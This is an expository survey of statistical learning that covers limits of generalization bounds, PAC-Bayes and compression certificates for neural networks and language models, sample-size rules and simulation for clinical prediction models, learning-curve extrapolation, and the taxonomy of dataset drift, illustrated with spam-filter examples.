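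Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that error bounds can grow with the number of training examples, n, a problem that better constants would not fix. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST samples of different sizes, one example at a time, until each network classified 99% of its training data correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, but the weights moved further from their starting values as n grew, and two leading norm-based bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data thus cut the test error by a factor of 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of almost five. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches.

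Nagarajan and Kolter traced the looseness to uniform convergence, the requirement that the margin hold for every classifier in a set at once. The finite-class and VC bounds both use uniform convergence. Shrinking the set can tighten such a bound, so they shrank it as far as possible, to the classifiers that the algorithm returns on the given problem, all with error rates below some small ε. In their examples, the best margin that uniform convergence can give is still at least 1 − ε.

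In the simplest example, each input consists of a signal that determines the label and a long string of random noise. The trained classifier relies on the signal to label new inputs, but its weights also contain traces of the noise in its training examples. If the noise in every training example changes sign, the classifier very probably gets all of them wrong. The altered sample is exactly as likely as the original. So for a typical sample, a classifier trained on the altered version errs on nearly the whole original sample, although its error rate on new inputs is below ε. A margin that covers every classifier in the set must be wide enough to cover this difference.

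These problems are constructed, and their networks are trained without explicit penalties on large weights. Nagarajan and Kolter leave open whether uniform convergence works with such penalties. Their result covers only proofs that use uniform convergence, so it does not rule out tight bounds proved by other methods.

### Why no estimate is accurate for every learner and problem

Gastpar and colleagues prove a limit on formulas that estimate a classifier's error rate from the classifier and its training data. For a class of large VC dimension d and a sample of n ≤ d/2 examples, no such formula can be accurate to better than about 1/8 across all learning algorithms and distributions, even if some classifier in the class makes no errors.

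Suppose that mail comes in d equally common kinds, that the class contains a filter for every labeling of them, and that the n training emails cover at most half of the kinds. Alice has a favourite filter, which she returns whenever it fits the training data. It labels every kind correctly, so her error rate is zero. Bob chooses at random among all the filters that fit the data. He mislabels about half of the kinds missing from the data, so his error rate is about 25% or more. An auditor who sees only the training emails and the filter can't tell whether Alice or Bob chose it, so any estimate of its error rate is off by about 12.5 percentage points or more in one of the two cases. The precise lower bound on this gap is (d − n)/(4d), which approaches 1/4 when n is small compared with d.

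Gastpar and colleagues stress that the inputs in this argument can be ordinary. They could be a collection of photographs, half of which the learner has seen. But the labels must be arbitrary, as in the no-free-lunch theorems.

Knowing the algorithm can help the auditor. If a learner ignores the data and always returns the same filter, the training emails serve as a test set, and the training error is an excellent estimate of the filter's true error. A second theorem shows that this advantage disappears for learners that do well on some problems. When the data are too few to settle every problem in the class, such a learner must do badly on others. If both groups of problems often produce the same training data, the auditor can't tell which group the current problem belongs to, even with a complete description of the algorithm.

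Their numerical example has 11 labels. Each input is a list of d whole numbers from 0 to 10, and its label is a weighted sum of those numbers, modulo 11. Any two different sets of weights disagree on 10/11 of the inputs, so the learned classifier has an error rate of either 0 or 91%. For a natural family of learners that favour some sets of weights and have fewer than d examples, no estimator comes within 45 percentage points of the true error rate with probability above 0.6, while guessing 0 or 91% at random would do so with probability 0.5.

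Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that how much this matters for published bounds is open to debate. Their definition of too little data may not fit the cases that people care about, and some published bounds may depend on the algorithm or the distribution in ways that the first theorem does not cover. One could also argue that a bound need not be tight everywhere, since anyone can check whether it is tight for a particular network. They recommend that authors state for which distributions or algorithms they expect a bound to be tight.

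A bound is useful in practice if it is valid on every problem and tight on the problems people actually have, even if it is loose on the rest.

### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

The union bound already allows for this. In the finite-class formula, every classifier receives an equal share of the failure chance δ. A developer can instead give each classifier h a weight P(h) before she sees the data, with weights that sum to at most one, and allow it a failure chance of P(h)·δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

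error rate ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Classifiers given a high probability P(h) before training get a narrow margin, and the others get a wider one. Setting P(h) to 2⁻ᴷ for a classifier that takes K bits to describe gives the description-length bound of the previous section. On 60,000 examples, a network with a million weights that compresses to 8,000 bits has a margin of 21.5 points, compared with 680 points without compression. The guarantee covers the compressed network, which may predict differently from the original.

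PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend the idea to randomised classifiers. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) After training, the developer chooses a distribution Q over classifiers and draws a new classifier from it for each prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

average error rate ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

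Both averages are over Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) when h is drawn from Q. If Q puts all its probability on one classifier h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). If a network still works when noise is added to its weights, Q can spread over a wide region, which makes the divergence smaller.

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this to obtain the first useful error bounds for networks with far more weights than examples. They trained networks to separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, then searched for a Q that made the bound as small as possible. The bounds were between about 16% and 22%, for randomised networks with a measured error of about 3%. For a network trained on random labels, the bound exceeded 100%, so it passes the random-label test that the classical bounds fail. Later work used compression and covered larger models,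 and in 2024 Sanae Lotfi and co-authors published bounds for compressed versions of language models such as GPT-2.

### What the recent bounds certify

The newest results differ in what they certify and in how much they rely on held-out data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) studies language models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) bounds the error of a prompt, the written instruction given to a language model. Bazinet and colleagues certify ordinary image networks without changing them. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) certifies two language models, also without changing them, and measures the loss in bits per token, where lower is better.

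| Work | Certified model | Data behind the bound | Measured | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Compressed fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-4B | 0.44 to 2.5 million training problems per field | varies by field | 6–11 points above measured error |
| Madras and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash with a chosen prompt | 150–300 labelled comments | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, MNIST | Original network | Labelled images, plus others without labels | 0.50% | 1.79% |
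| Bazinet and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Original network | Labelled images, plus others without labels | 5.84% | 17.36% |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, GPT-2 Small | Original model | 70,000 held-out sequences | 7.37 bits | 14.84 bits (guessing: 15.62) |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, Gemma-2B | Original model | 70,000 held-out sequences | 6.43 bits | 13.60 bits (guessing: 17.97) |

Zhu and colleagues use a 95% confidence level, as do Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal. Madras and colleagues use 90%, and Bazinet and colleagues use 99%.

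Zhu and colleagues come closest to the original aim of computing a tight error bound for a large model from its training data. They fine-tune a teacher model without restrictions, then train a student from the same base model to imitate it. In the student, they adjust very few numbers and round each of those to one of five levels. The bound penalizes only the description length of this update. On the three smaller datasets, which cover mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the penalty is 7–8 points, which by their formula corresponds to an update of less than a kilobyte. The student keeps 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. The bound does not apply to the teacher, and ordinary fine-tuning of the 4-billion-parameter model gave vacuous bounds even in its smallest standard form.

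The base model does not loosen the bound in this calculation because the theorem assumes the model was fixed before the training problems were drawn. Some of the general-knowledge problems come from public benchmarks such as MMLU. If Qwen3.5's original training data included them, that assumption fails, and the student's training score may be inflated in a way the bound does not correct for.

Madras and colleagues certify the prompt "Is this hate speech?". Their weights P(h) are the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible prompts after reading a short description of the task. Under these weights, the prompt takes only about 25 bits to encode. A much longer prompt, chosen for accuracy alone, had an error limit of 163%, although its measured error was 14.1%. Madras and colleagues concede that a limit of 46.8% is too high to be useful. At the same confidence, 160 held-out comments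 would have placed the limit 8.5 points above the error measured on them. The comments come from a public dataset, so the premise about earlier training matters here too.

An error bound for a compressed network gives little information about the original network. Bazinet and colleagues avoid this problem by training a surrogate, a second network simple enough to have a good error bound. Whenever the original network misclassifies an input, either the surrogate misclassifies it too or the two networks disagree. The original's error rate is therefore at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement, which can be measured without labels.

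Their best results depend on held-out labels, however. The surrogate behind the figures in the table learned from a random part of the labelled data, and its own error limit comes from the rest, which served as a test set. With surrogates certified by compression or PAC-Bayes, the best limits were 3.45% on MNIST and 28.13% on CIFAR-10. Even these surrogates had first trained on a separate part of the data, up to 70% of it for CIFAR-10. In the compression experiment on CIFAR-10, the further training that the bound had to account for improved the surrogate only marginally, if at all.

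The sum of the two rates is also a loose bound when the original is much better than the surrogate. In the same experiment, the surrogate had a measured error of 14.95% and an error bound of 20.15%, and adding the disagreement rate raised the bound for the original to 35.06%. Many of the disagreements must be cases in which the original was right and the surrogate wrong. Each of these adds to the bound twice, as an error of the surrogate and as a disagreement.

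Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compute their bound without the language models' training data. They freeze each model, express its internal activity as a combination of features from a fixed dictionary, and loosen the bound to account for the choice of which features to keep. They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound. With 70,000 sequences, its margin would be less than 0.1 bits, whereas their limit for GPT-2 Small is more than 7 bits above the measured loss. They accept the looser bound to link performance to the sparsity of the model's internal features.

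Much of that difference arises because the formula overcounts the ways to choose features. For GPT-2 Small they keep 24,399 of 24,576 features, and the formula adds about 7 bits for that choice. Choosing which features to keep is the same as choosing which 177 to drop, and there are far fewer ways to do that than the formula allows. An exact count would reduce the added term to about 1.4 bits and the limit to about 9.3.

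*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports error bounds for 30 unmodified networks, some with more than 600 million weights, trained on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet. It divides the inputs into 200 regions and gives a bound of 30.3% for ConvNext Large, whose measured error is 15.6%. The theorem behind this bound cannot hold as stated. It allows the model to depend on the training data, but the bound is just the training error plus a term computed from the number of training examples in each region. Here that term is 26.5 percentage points for every network. A network that had memorised random labels for the same photographs would have a training error of zero and a bound of 26.5%, but it would err on 99.9% of new ones. The theorem therefore fails the same test as the classical bounds, but by giving a bound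 that is too low.

### The same distribution in use

All of these bounds require the training examples to be drawn independently from the distribution that the classifier will meet in use. Neither compression nor the surrogate method's unlabelled data relaxes this requirement. A developer could measure how often her filter and its surrogate disagree on next month's mail, but the bound on the surrogate's own error would still be for last year's mail.

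Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail when the deployment distribution differs from the training distribution, unless labelled data from the new distribution are available. If the model was chosen without looking at those data, they serve as a test set. The penalty for description length then disappears, leaving only a Hoeffding margin, which is the same guarantee any test set provides.

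## How required sample sizes are estimated in practice

No theorem gives the number of emails a developer must label, so in practice she estimates it from a rule of thumb, a formula, a simulation or a small pilot sample. Most of the rules and formulas come from medicine, where researchers build clinical prediction models. These models estimate each patient's probability of some event, such as a heart attack within five years. A model becomes a classifier once doctors treat everyone above a chosen probability.

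### Events per variable

The oldest rule is to have at least 10 events per variable, where an event is a patient who has the outcome the model predicts and a variable is a characteristic the model may use. A model with 10 variables then needs at least 100 events. If 5% of patients have the outcome, that means at least 2,000 patients.

The evidence for requiring ten events per variable is thin. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) examined three earlier simulation studies, only one of which supported the rule. Its own simulations showed that the problems caused by having few events per variable also depend on other factors, such as the total number of patients. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) lists later recommendations ranging from 5 events per variable,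 for weakly correlated variables and a model that penalises large coefficients, to 20. None of these numbers depends on how strongly the variables predict the outcome.

Another convention is to make the training set a multiple of the size of the test set. In their COVID-19 example, Arifin and Yaacob need 980 test patients and assume a 75:25 split, which gives 2,940 training patients. The factor of three does not depend on how hard it is to recognise COVID-19 on an X-ray.

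### The Riley criteria

In *Sample size formulae for developing a multivariable prediction model*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing the rule with a formula for overfitting. A regression fitted to few patients exaggerates the differences between them. The calibration slope measures this exaggeration on new patients, using log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)) for a predicted probability q. At a slope of 0.9, the predicted differences in log-odds have to shrink by a tenth to match the observed outcomes.

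The full method, published in 2019, sets three conditions, and the developer adopts the largest of the three sample sizes:

- The expected calibration slope, also called the shrinkage factor, is at least 0.9.
- The optimism is small: the model's R², a measure of fit from 0 to 1, is at most 0.05 higher in the development data than in the population.
- The data give a precise estimate of the average risk, usually to within 5 percentage points.

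The first condition is typically the strictest. For a model with p coefficients, the slope is approximately 1 − p/χ², where χ² measures how much better the model fits than one that gives every patient the same risk. This statistic grows in proportion to the number of patients n. It equals −n·ln(1 − R²/S), where R² is the fit the developer anticipates in the population, in a version due to Cox and Snell. Dividing by the shrinkage factor S allows for the better fit in the development data. Setting the slope equal to S and solving for n gives

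n = p / ((S − 1)·ln(1 − R²/S))

*A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk* (2026) applies the criteria to complications of pregnancy. The model has 118 coefficients, 7.6% of the deliveries count as events, and the researchers expect an R² of 0.20 (0.083 in the Cox–Snell version). The formula requires 12,196 deliveries with 927 events, or 7.9 events per coefficient. The second condition alone would require about 5,400 deliveries and the third only 108. If the researchers had expected an R² of 0.10, they would have needed about 24,900 deliveries, or 16 events per coefficient, so no fixed number of events per variable could be right in both cases.

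The formula applies to ordinary regression without penalties, and it gives too few patients when the model is good at separating patients who have the event from those who don't. Separation is usually measured by the C-statistic, the probability that a random patient with the event receives a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, report that reaching the target slope can take 20% more patients than the formula gives at a C-statistic of 0.8, 50% more at 0.85 and twice as many at 0.9. They correct for this by entering a lower C-statistic in the formula. For an event that 10% of patients have, they replace 0.85 with 0.804, which raises the sample size by 42%.

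A more basic limitation is that the slope condition controls overfitting but not error. A model can have a slope of 1 and still separate patients little better than chance. The developer has to specify how well the finished model could predict, as the anticipated R², before she has any data to estimate it from.

### Enough on average, or enough with 80% probability

Suppose a hundred hospitals each sample 1,000 patients from the same population and fit the same kind of model. The models will perform differently because the samples differ. Under the mean criterion, 1,000 patients are enough if the models' average performance reaches the target. Under the assurance criterion, 1,000 are enough if a model has at least an 80% chance of reaching the target, which means about 80 or more of the hundred models should reach it.

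M(D) denotes the performance in the population of a model trained on sample D. Under the mean criterion, the required sample size is the smallest n at which the average of M(D) over all samples of size n reaches the target. Under the assurance criterion, it is the smallest n at which the 20th percentile of M(D) reaches the target, so that at least 80% of samples produce a model that meets it. A developer collects only one sample, so the assurance criterion is closer to what she wants to know. It resembles a guarantee with δ = 20%, but it holds only for the population she assumed in the calculation.

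When a model has few predictors, a sample size that meets a calibration target on average can still leave a large chance of unacceptable calibration. Pavlou and colleagues simulated an event that 10% of patients have and a model with a C-statistic of 0.7. They chose each sample size so that the median calibration slope was 0.9, and counted a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 as acceptable. With 12 predictors, 73% of the models were acceptable, but with 4 predictors only 54% were. Raising that 54% to 80% took 2.7 times as many patients. This is because a model with few predictors needs few patients to reach the target on average, and results vary a lot between small samples. With 18 or more predictors, aiming for the median slope and aiming for an 80% chance of an acceptable slope gave similar sample sizes.

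### How pmsims searches

The software package pmsims finds either sample size by simulation. *Adaptive Gaussian Process Search for Simulation-Based Sample Size Estimation* (Olaniran, Shamsutdinova and colleagues, 2026) describes the search. The user first states how common the event is, how many predictors there are and how well the model would perform with unlimited data. The package builds an artificial population with these properties. In the standard version, the predictors are independent and normally distributed, and those that affect the outcome all have the same effect. The user then sets a target for performance somewhat below the level expected with unlimited data.

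Next, the package finds two sample sizes that the required size lies between. It simulates training sets of a rough initial size, fits models to them, and tests the models on a large simulated test set. If the models fall short of the target performance, the package doubles the size, and if they reach it, the package halves the size. It repeats this until it has tried one size that is too small and one that is large enough. This step assumes that more data never make the model worse.

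Within the bracket, the package fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This is a smooth curve with a margin of uncertainty at every point, and the package uses it to choose the next size to try. At that size it simulates 20 new training sets, fits 20 models and records their average performance, or the 20th percentile if the user wants assurance. It then updates the curve and repeats until it reaches a set number of model fits. Olaniran and colleagues recommend about 1,000. The answer is the smallest size at which the curve reaches the target.

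In one of their examples, 5% of patients have the event, the model has 10 predictors and the C-statistic with unlimited data is 0.80. Achieving an average slope of 0.9 requires 1,566 patients, while an 80% chance of reaching that slope requires 3,515. When they repeated the search 100 times, the estimated sample sizes had a standard deviation of about a quarter of their mean. With 100 predictors, the two criteria require 17,958 and 23,955 patients, so the gap is again proportionally smaller for the larger model. Models trained on the sizes recommended by the average criterion came within 1% of their targets. This is a good test of the search, but it is little evidence of how the models would perform on real patients, because the validation data came from the same artificial population.

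Shamsutdinova and colleagues applied eight methods of estimating sample size to three sets of clinical conditions and found that the results depended heavily on the method. For 10 predictors, an event rate of 6.3% and a C-statistic of 0.82, the estimates for logistic regression ranged from 200 to 6,000 patients. Part of this spread arises because the methods use different targets, but even for the same target, a slope of 0.9 with assurance, pmsims gave 3,510 and an older simulation package gave 940. They call the two packages comparable, which fits the other two cases better (4,198 against 5,047, and 1,439 against 1,857). On average, machine-learning models needed 5 to 10 times as many patients as regression.

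Phan-Trong, Gupta and Venkatesh (2026), in *A Statistical Approach to Estimate Sample Size of Machine Learning Models*, start from a model trained on pilot data rather than from an invented population. They approximate this model with a network that is linear within each of many regions of the input space. They then look for the smallest sample with which a standard statistical test would probably detect the local relationship in most of that space. A sample of this size reduces the risk of missing an effect, but a detectable effect may still be too weak to classify cases well.

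### Extrapolating a learning curve

A developer with a pilot sample can also measure how her own classifier improves. She trains it on random subsets of different sizes, tests each version on separate emails, averages over several repetitions and fits a formula to the results. The usual choice is a power law:

error(n) = a + b·n^(−c)

In the error curve a + b·n^(−c), n is the number of examples, a is the error that remains with unlimited data, b sets the scale, and c determines how fast the error falls. Reaching a target error t above a requires n = (b/(t − a))^(1/c) examples.

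Suppose the pilot errors are 17.5% with 500 training emails, 14.5% with 1,000 and 12.2% with 2,000, and her target is 8%. A curve with a floor of 5%, b = 1.5 and c = 0.4 fits these numbers. It reaches 8% at (1.5/0.03)^2.5, or about 17,700 emails, but curves with other floors fit the pilot errors nearly as well.

| Floor (a) | b | c | Error at 500 | At 1,000 | At 2,000 | At 8,000 | Emails needed for 8% |
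|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | 0.26 | 17.5% | 14.6% | 12.2% | 8.5% | about 10,000 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.40 | 17.5% | 14.5% | 12.2% | 9.1% | about 17,700 |
| 7% | 2.5 | 0.51 | 17.5% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 9.6% | about 50,000 |
| 8% | 3.52 | 0.58 | 17.6% | 14.4% | 12.3% | 9.9% | unreachable |

All four curves stay within about 0.1 percentage points of the pilot results. With 2,000 test emails, the standard error of a measured rate of 14.5% is 0.8 points, so the developer can't tell from the pilot which curve is right. Using the same test emails for every training size cancels some of this noise, but she would still be relying on differences of a tenth of a point to decide whether she needs 10,000 emails or can never reach her target. Fitting software returns only the best-fitting curve, which hides the problem. The curves don't visibly separate until about 8,000 emails, four times the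 size of the pilot.

### Three recent tests

Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Samples to Label for an Application Given a Foundation Model?*, extrapolated from very small pilots. They trained simple linear classifiers to detect 21 findings on chest X-rays, such as rib fractures or a mass in the lung. Three foundation models, large networks already trained on about a million medical images each, turned the X-rays into numerical features for the classifiers, as did a fourth network trained on everyday photographs, for comparison. Only the linear classifiers learned from the labels. The researchers fitted a power law to results from at most 50 positive cases and calculated how many positive cases would bring the C-statistic to 0.90.

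The predicted sample size varied widely with the choice of foundation model. For a lung mass, it was 53 positive cases with XraySigLIP, 7,605 with XrayCLIP and more than a million with the network trained on everyday photographs. Each positive case came with five negative ones, so 53 positive cases meant 318 labelled images in total.

Nechaev and colleagues conclude that the early part of the curve reliably predicts where it levels off. The early slope did correlate with the final score across findings and models, but the individual predictions are less convincing. For atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), the fit with XraySigLIP predicted a C-statistic of 0.90 at 67 cases, but the classifier reached only 0.81 with all the available data. For rib fractures, the prediction was 92 cases, and the final score was 0.87. The researchers had also restricted the plateau to values between 0.8 and 1.0,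 so the fit could not predict a plateau of 0.75. Near a plateau, a small error in the predicted score also leads to a large error in the predicted sample size.

In *Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, Kruzel and Klein (2026) used six public datasets of motion-sensor recordings to train a network to recognise what a person is doing or where they carry their phone. They trained it on ten sample sizes per task and found that accuracy = a·ln(n) + b, where n is the sample size, fitted better than a power law. For tasks with more than two classes, they also fitted curves to only the smallest sizes and compared them with a reference curve. Curves fitted to two sizes deviated from the reference by an average of 0.5% on one dataset and 43% on another.

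A logarithmic curve has no upper limit, so extrapolating from it is risky. On the dataset of phone positions, the curve fitted to the three smallest sizes predicts an accuracy of 139% at the largest. The deviations also shrink partly because the early fits share data with the reference curve. It is also unclear what counts as one sample. Kruzel and Klein describe their samples as one-second windows that overlap by half. The smallest dataset contains 1.8 hours of recordings, or about 13,000 such windows, but they report training on 350,000 samples from it. Whatever the unit, neighbouring samples from one person are far from independent.

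The largest test is a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers predicted who would have a child within three years (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict*). In one part they trained models on population register data for 4 million people, and in the other on survey data for 987. The score was F1, which is 1 for a perfect model and combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted.

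The best register model had an F1 score of 0.59. It scored 0.50 when trained on a sample as small as the survey's, so roughly 4,000 times as much data added 0.09. The gains were marginal beyond about 100,000 people. The best survey model scored 0.76, and its gains diminished after about 1,000 people, although the researchers could measure them only up to 1,688. Births are more common in the survey sample, which raises F1, but the survey model still scored 0.63 to 0.68 after adjustments for this.

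The survey's main advantage was that it asked people whether they intended to have children. A plateau is therefore specific to the inputs and the learner. Sivak and colleagues simulated the chance involved in conception and pregnancy and estimated that the best achievable score on the register data was 0.88 to 0.96. This chance alone does not explain why the register model levelled off at 0.59.

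### Curves that do not fall smoothly

Under a power law, the error always falls as the sample grows, and each additional example helps less than the one before. In a 2022 review, Tom Viering and Marco Loog collected many cases in which one of these properties fails. Some curves peak, meaning the error falls, rises and falls again. In certain linear classifiers, the peak occurs when the number of training examples is close to the number of input features. Other curves dip, meaning the error rises and never recovers.

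A spam filter can get worse with more training data, even when the data are i.i.d. Suppose half of all mail is spam. Every legitimate email has a score of 0, while 90% of spam has a score of 1 and the other 10% has a score of −11. The filter averages the scores in each class and assigns a new email to the class with the nearer average. After one training email from each class, the spam average is 1 with probability 90%, and the filter then misses only the spam at −11, for an error rate of 5%. Otherwise the average is −11, and the error rate is 45%. The expected error rate is therefore 9%. With unlimited data, the spam average settles at −0.2, all the spam at 1 is classified as legitimate, and the error rate is 45%. A pilot that trained the filter on a few emails would therefore have made a larger training set look more promising than it was.

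The first version of the Learning Curve Database, from 2022, suggested that such behaviour is rare in practice. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) trained standard learners on 72 carefully selected tabular datasets, with four times as many sample sizes as the first version and 25 repetitions at each size. They tested whether any rise in error, or any bulge above a straight line between two points on the curve, was too large to be noise. About 14% of the curves failed at least one of these tests, including 7% that dipped and 4% that peaked.

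The failures were concentrated in certain learners. The failure rate was 1.5% for decision trees, 3% for random forests and 5% for logistic regression, but 28% for simple neural networks and 58% for one type of support vector machine. Since the significance level allows up to 5% false alarms, the low figures may be noise. Rescaling the inputs removed most of the failures in neural networks but did little for most other learners. The squared error of a fitted power law was typically more than ten times larger on curves that rose somewhere than on those that did not. Yan and colleagues used default settings throughout, and tuning each learner might remove some of the failures.

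### What a pilot sample can settle

A pilot establishes the error at its own sample size, with the same guarantee as any other test. If 2,000 emails already bring the error below 8%, the developer doesn't need to extrapolate. When the curve is smooth, the pilot is also a fair guide to the error at the next larger sample size. The four curves in the table predict errors between 10.2% and 10.9% at 4,000 emails.

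A pilot can't establish the error floor, and more pilot points help only if they extend to larger samples. Even a long, smooth learning curve doesn't prove where the floor is, because under the slow-rate theorems, the error can stall just beyond the last measurement. The learner that performs best on 2,000 emails in a pilot also may not be the best at 20,000. Yan and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly discards the worst learners at small sample sizes. It nearly always ended with the best learner or the runner-up when the learning curves rarely crossed, but did so less often when the curves crossed frequently.

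If the curve flattens early, the developer cannot tell from the pilot alone whether the remaining errors come from chance, missing information or a poor learner. Trying another learner or another input on the emails already labelled takes far less work than labelling 50,000 more. The developer can then label in stages, refit the curve after each stage, plan for the full range of sample sizes consistent with the fit, and stop when the classifier meets the target on a fresh test set.

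Like the guarantees in the earlier sections, all these estimates require the population to stay the same. Pavlou and colleagues specify that this means no change in the distribution of the predictors, the relationship between predictors and outcome, or how common the outcome is.

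## What drift is and which changes count as drift

Drift is a difference between the training distribution and the deployment distribution, or a change in the deployment distribution over time. Both distributions cover labels as well as inputs, so drift includes cases where the inputs look the same as before but the correct labels have changed. It also includes a mismatch present from the first day of deployment because the training data were unlike the cases the classifier is meant for.

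### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Write x for an input, such as an email, and y for its label. The joint probability p(x, y) is the probability that a random case has both, and it splits into two factors in either of two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x)·p(y|x) = p(y)·p(x|y)

The probability of an input occurring with a given label can be written as the frequency of the input times the probability of the label given that input, or as the frequency of the label times the probability of the input given that label. The three main kinds of drift differ in which of these factors change. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives examples from a program that selects property news for someone looking for an apartment.

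| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Frequency of the inputs, p(x) | Probability of each label given the input | A new editor changes the writing style, but the same topics remain relevant |
| Label shift | Frequency of the classes, p(y) | Inputs typical of each class | A crisis brings more articles about homes and fewer about holiday houses |
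| Concept shift | Probability of a label given the same input | Possibly p(x), but not necessarily | The reader buys a home and starts looking for a holiday house |

These kinds can overlap. Suppose 30% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail mention an invoice. If 20% of all mail is spam, then 60% of the emails that mention an invoice are spam. If the share of spam falls to 10%, that figure drops to 40%, and the best guess for these emails changes from spam to legitimate, even though nobody writes differently. This label shift is also a concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists the probability of a label given the input among the things that change under label shift. That probability stays the same only if each input can belong to only one class.

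Cause and effect often explain why one factor stays fixed while another changes. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) uses the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not the risk of a given habit, so it causes covariate shift. When a classifier predicts a disease from its symptoms, the label causes the inputs. A flu epidemic increases the share of patients with flu without changing the symptoms flu causes, which is label shift.

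Real changes are often neither pure covariate shift nor pure label shift. For example, mutations and partly effective vaccines can change a disease's symptoms while its frequency is also changing (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*).

The kind of drift also depends on which inputs the classifier receives. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) describes a model that predicts temperature from place and time alone. As the climate warms, temperatures rise for the same place and season, which is concept shift for this model. If its inputs included the concentration of greenhouse gases, much of the change would be covariate shift.

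### How the names arose

Researchers agree far more on the mathematics than on the names. Schlimmer and Granger (1986) made an early use of the term "concept drift" in *Beyond incremental processing*, where they noted that good indicators of rain can become poor ones for months after a volcanic eruption. "Covariate shift" comes from a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. "Dataset shift" means any difference in the joint distribution between training and use. That term comes from the 2009 book, which grew out of a 2006 workshop.

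Researchers who study continuous data streams kept the older name, concept drift, for much the same idea. Gama and colleagues define it as any change in the joint distribution over time and call the drift "real" if the probability of a label given the input changes. They list several conflicting definitions of "virtual drift".

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found the same problem with covariate shift. Most definitions require the probability of a label given the input to stay the same, but one requires it to change. They proposed a common vocabulary, in which a change in that probability counts as concept shift only if the frequency of the inputs stays the same. The paper's conclusion misstates its own definition of label shift by holding the wrong factor fixed. A decade later, Bayram and colleagues still found different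 names for the same kind of drift and the same name for different kinds. NannyML, a company that develops methods for detecting drift, uses the newer term "data drift" for any change in the joint distribution. Below, "drift" has this broad meaning, and the three narrower names have the meanings given in the table.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Gama and colleagues also classify drift by its course over time. Drift is sudden when, for example, a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration. It is incremental when it passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old and new states alternate for a while, as when the reader keeps returning to news about apartments before settling on holiday houses. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns, as happens in fashion. In practice, these patterns often occur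 together.

Whether a seasonal change counts as drift depends on the period each distribution covers. A spam filter trained on a full year of mail has examples from every season, so its error rate over the whole next year may match the test result even if its error rate in December does not.

### Harmful and harmless drift

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend on whether drift is harmful, not on what kind of drift it is. They call drift harmful if the classifier's error rate after deployment exceeds its error rate on the training distribution by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, and harmless otherwise.

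Suppose a filter marks an email as spam if it has more than five links. It misclassifies spam with five links or fewer and legitimate mail with more than five. The table gives its error rate last year and after five possible changes.

| Case | Share of mail with 0, 1–5 and over 5 links | Share of spam in each group | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 45%, 10%, 45% | 2%, 32%, 98% | 5.0% |
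| Covariate shift towards many links | 10%, 10%, 80% | 2%, 32%, 98% | 5.0% |
| Covariate shift away from borderline mail | 18%, 2%, 80% | 2%, 32%, 98% | 2.6% |
| Covariate shift towards borderline mail | 30%, 40%, 30% | 2%, 32%, 98% | 14.0% |
| Concept shift in borderline mail | 45%, 10%, 45% | 2%, 10%, 98% | 2.8% |
| Concept shift in mail without links | 45%, 10%, 45% | 22%, 32%, 98% | 14.0% |

In the second and third rows, emails with many links rise from just under half of the mail to four-fifths, yet the error rate stays the same or falls. In the last row, the number of links per email has the same distribution as last year, but the error rate nearly triples. Tasche (2023) notes that joint distributions with the same distribution of inputs cannot be told apart using unlabelled data. In the extreme case, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions, the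 probabilities of the two labels swap for every input. The filter's error rate would then rise from 5% to 95% without any change in the emails.

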